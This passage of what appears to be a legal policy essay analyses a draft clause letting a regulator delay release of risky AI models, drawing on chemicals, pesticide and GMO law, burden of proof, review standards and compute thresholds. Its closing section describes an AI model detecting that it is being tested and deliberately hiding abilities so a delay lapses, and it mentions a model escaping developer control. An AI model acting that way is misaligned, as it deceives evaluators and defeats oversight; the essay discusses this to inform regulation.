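The evidence threshold follows *Telstra* in accepting rigorous theory as well as data, and *Pfizer* in excluding conjecture. The draft includes the words "need not be likely" because a US court in the right whale case read "likely" as more likely than not. This threshold will produce false alarms. The regulator estimates only a 20% chance that the model gives dangerous help, and on that estimate four out of five such delays would hold back a harmless model. The draft also leaves open how much risk is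 acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

Paragraph 3 requires the regulator to decide ("shall") but leaves the content of the decision to its discretion ("may"). The WTO's Biotech panel supports the duty to decide, since it held that caution does not excuse indefinite delay. The closest statutory model is the US Toxic Substances Control Act (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. Since a 2016 amendment, EPA must make an affirmative finding on safety before the chemical can go on sale (EPA, 2016). If EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the chemical remains uncleared.

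That Act is stricter than the draft in one respect. If the information is insufficient and the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", EPA "shall issue an order" that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary, without considering cost. Copying this rule would greatly help the public-interest group, but it could force the regulator to hold back a very useful model over a small doubt. The Delaney clause also showed that when a finding triggers an automatic result, the agency has a reason to dispute the finding. The draft therefore lets the regulator decide whether to delay a model, and the group cannot compel a delay.

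Even so, blocking release until the regulator decides will be unpopular with developers. In *Fixing the TSCA New Chemicals Program*, the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, complains of delays and urges EPA to stop assessing "hypothetical, speculative scenarios" so that it can meet the 90-day deadline. AI developers would probably make the same complaint.

The draft assigns the burden of proof in the same order as *Telstra*. Someone must first show reasonable grounds for concern, and the developer must then produce evidence. US chemicals law again offers a precedent. EPA can require new information when it needs it to review a notice (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), and manufacturers pay for the testing, as Garwood explained in a 1990 appeals court ruling. The drawback is that the company that wants to release the model may also run the tests, so the regulator must be able to repeat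 them.

A group that sues faces a different evidence problem. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about AI often fail before trial because claimants must present evidence to obtain the company's documents, but need those documents to get the evidence. Published reasons would help, and a judge could read the full report without publishing details that might help an attacker.

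The clause limits renewal because of the EU pesticide extensions. US chemicals law lets EPA extend its review by no more than 90 days in total, and EPA must publish reasons that a court can check. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders against AI models expire after thirty days unless new evidence supports renewal. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, allows only 72 hours unless the government goes to court. A 72-hour limit is sensible for an emergency but too short to repeat a trial. The drawback of any firm limit is that a model may be released while serious doubts remain.

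Under the clause, courts review conclusions lightly and evidence strictly, as in the cypermethrin case. Courts applying this standard will let some mistaken delays and clearances stand. A statute cannot set the standard of review for constitutional claims, and a US developer might bring such a claim by arguing that the order restricts free speech.

Allowing outsiders to sue also has precedents. Environmental groups won the extension judgments in the EU. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2020) allows citizens' suits over chemicals, and in the Maine case Selya accepted such a suit over a "reasonable prospect" of a serious, near-term threat. The draft excludes commercial rivals, who might sue only to slow a competitor. A group suing in US federal court would also need to show a concrete injury to its members, which could be difficult if each of them faces a risk of 1 in 30 million.

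Because of *Fidenato*, paragraph 8 is meant to stop a court from treating this power as the only one available. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bill would instead bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Preserving other powers protects the public if the new regulator fails, but a developer whose model the regulator has cleared could still face a sudden export control order like the one against Fable 5.

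### The dispute under the new draft

The developer would argue that the difference between 9 and 4 is noise and does not amount to "reasonable grounds". It would add that rival models already give the same help, so releasing this one would not "materially" raise the risk. A court would ask whether the regulator had considered both points. If the regulator had, the court would probably uphold the first 90 days, because the delay is short and gives the evaluator time to answer the question.

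A court should be careful with the argument about rivals. If each developer may offer slightly more help than the last, the danger can become very large even though no single release makes a material difference. The General Court recognized the same problem in the pesticide extensions and solved it by considering the extensions together.

Renewal would depend on the larger trial. Suppose it has 200 volunteers in each group and finds the same proportions, with 45 workable plans in one group and 20 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a thousand, so the regulator could renew the delay and would have a good case for a longer restriction. If the figures were 25 and 22, the regulator would have little basis for renewal and the delay would lapse.

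In the mirror case, the developer has a reason to sue if the regulator does nothing, because it cannot release the model. If the regulator instead clears the release in two sentences that ignore the trial, the group could have the clearance set aside for lack of proper reasons, though the court could not choose a delay on the regulator's behalf. The court would need to suspend the release while it heard the case, because a judgment would achieve little once thousands of people had the weights.

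| Clause | Main words in dispute | Developer challenges the delay | Group challenges inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio-style | "Cost-effective"; "as a reason" | Regulator wins only if another section lets it delay a release | Group wins if the regulator relied on uncertainty |
| EU-style | "Precautionary principle" | Regulator probably wins in an EU court; unpredictable elsewhere | Group probably loses |
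| Cartagena-style | "Insufficient information" | Regulator probably wins | Group almost certainly loses |
| New draft | "Reasonable grounds"; "materially" | Regulator probably wins the first 90 days | Inaction blocks release; group can challenge a poorly reasoned clearance |

### Rules, standards and who updates them

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "more than 50 people", which settle the answer in advance, from standards, such as "reasonable grounds", which leave it to later judgement. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, recounts how Congress tried both in regulating steamboats. An 1838 act required "suitable" lifeboats and safe boilers without defining either, so requirements varied from one inspector to the next. In 1852 Congress specified boiler materials, pressure tests and numbers of lifeboats, but local officials still carried out the inspections,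 and many boats remained dangerous. An 1871 act created a central inspection service that could write safety rules itself. That history supports having legislators define the danger and an expert body keep the technical details current.

The technical details in AI laws are mostly thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity, such as the computing used in training, with a fixed value. When lawmakers choose a threshold, they must compromise between what they care about and what they can measure.

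California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. From 2027, an agency could have changed the bill's computing figure but not its cost figure. It could therefore have exempted more models, but could not have brought in dangerous ones that cost less than $100 million to train. ARI's blueprint also combines the two figures, but its $100 million refers to everything a developer spends on training in a year, so a fall in the cost of individual models matters less.

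Paragraph 9 of the draft lets the regulator change both the quantity and its value. US chemicals law has long had a similar provision. As it stood in 2011, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* required EPA to review its standards for test data at least once every 12 months. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that updating may be difficult for AI, because a system's abilities also come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A regulator that could only raise or lower a figure for training would miss changes in either.

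A regulator that can update the requirements can also weaken them. Under political pressure, it could raise the computing threshold until no model needed testing. ARI would let regulators add areas of risk but never remove one, which prevents quiet weakening but keeps obsolete requirements in place. The draft allows changes in both directions but requires a published rule, which opponents can at least challenge.

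### Would precise wording date, or invite evasion?

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that precise AI laws quickly become outdated and are then hard to remove. They point out that computing thresholds written for a few giant models will soon cover many ordinary ones. They prefer the common law, in which judges apply standards such as "reasonableness" to each new case.

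Dickinson and Frazier are right that computing thresholds become outdated, but fifty deaths will be as serious in 2036 as in 2026. The common law is also poorly suited to an attack that might happen once and kill 10,000 people, because it works mainly by compensating people after an injury, and judges refine it by deciding many similar cases. Dickinson and Frazier themselves accept temporary statutes for truly novel systemic risks.

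Two of their suggestions would improve the draft. A sunset clause would end the law unless legislators renewed it, which would force them to look at the record. ARI's whole plan, for example, would expire after nine years. A sunrise clause would postpone the start until the regulator had enough expert staff. The delay is especially important for this draft because, under paragraph 3, an unprepared regulator would block releases just by being slow.

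A more serious objection is that a developer could read the draft clause and plan around it. It might publish a harmless model and, a week later, an add-on that restores the dangerous ability. It might also call the release a limited preview or look for a lenient evaluator. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI raised the last concern about Anthropic's draft, predicting that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks.

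Accreditation closes only the last of these loopholes. To close the others, the statute could define release as giving access to anyone outside the company, and treat linked steps as one release. Deciding which steps are "linked" takes judgment, so this would bring back some of the uncertainty that a precise text was meant to remove. That is still better than leaving the loopholes open, as Congress did in 1852, when it regulated steamboat boilers but did not ban racing, so crews could obey the boiler rules and still race each other.

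The draft deliberately covers a model's release but not its use inside the company. ARI's blueprint covers both, because a model can become dangerous before release. Legislators worried mainly about a model escaping its developer's control should follow ARI on this point, although inspecting a company's internal work is far more intrusive than delaying a product.

### Where the comparison with chemicals and crops fails

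Unlike a pesticide, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by hiding an ability it would use elsewhere. A clean test result for a model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean toxicity study. Under paragraph 5, a delay could lapse because the model had performed badly on purpose.

The regulator should be able to rely on other evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings or reports from earlier users. But if it could dismiss every clean test result as possible deception, no developer could satisfy it. A fair rule would let the regulator discount a test only if there was specific evidence that the model had recognised it as a test.

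Chemicals also stay the same after sale, whereas users can retrain a published model or connect it to new tools. An assessment of the original may soon be out of date. A government can withdraw a pesticide by ordering shops to stop selling it and waiting for farmers to use up their stocks, but copies of a published model can last indefinitely. Modified crops are a closer comparison because their seeds can spread, though much more slowly than a file.

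Finally, the harm in this dispute depends on a person who intends it. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a given dose will injure because the chemical does not respond to precautions, whereas an attacker can switch to another model if the regulator delays this one. The benefit of a delay therefore depends partly on what rival developers have already published, including developers in countries where the statute does not apply.
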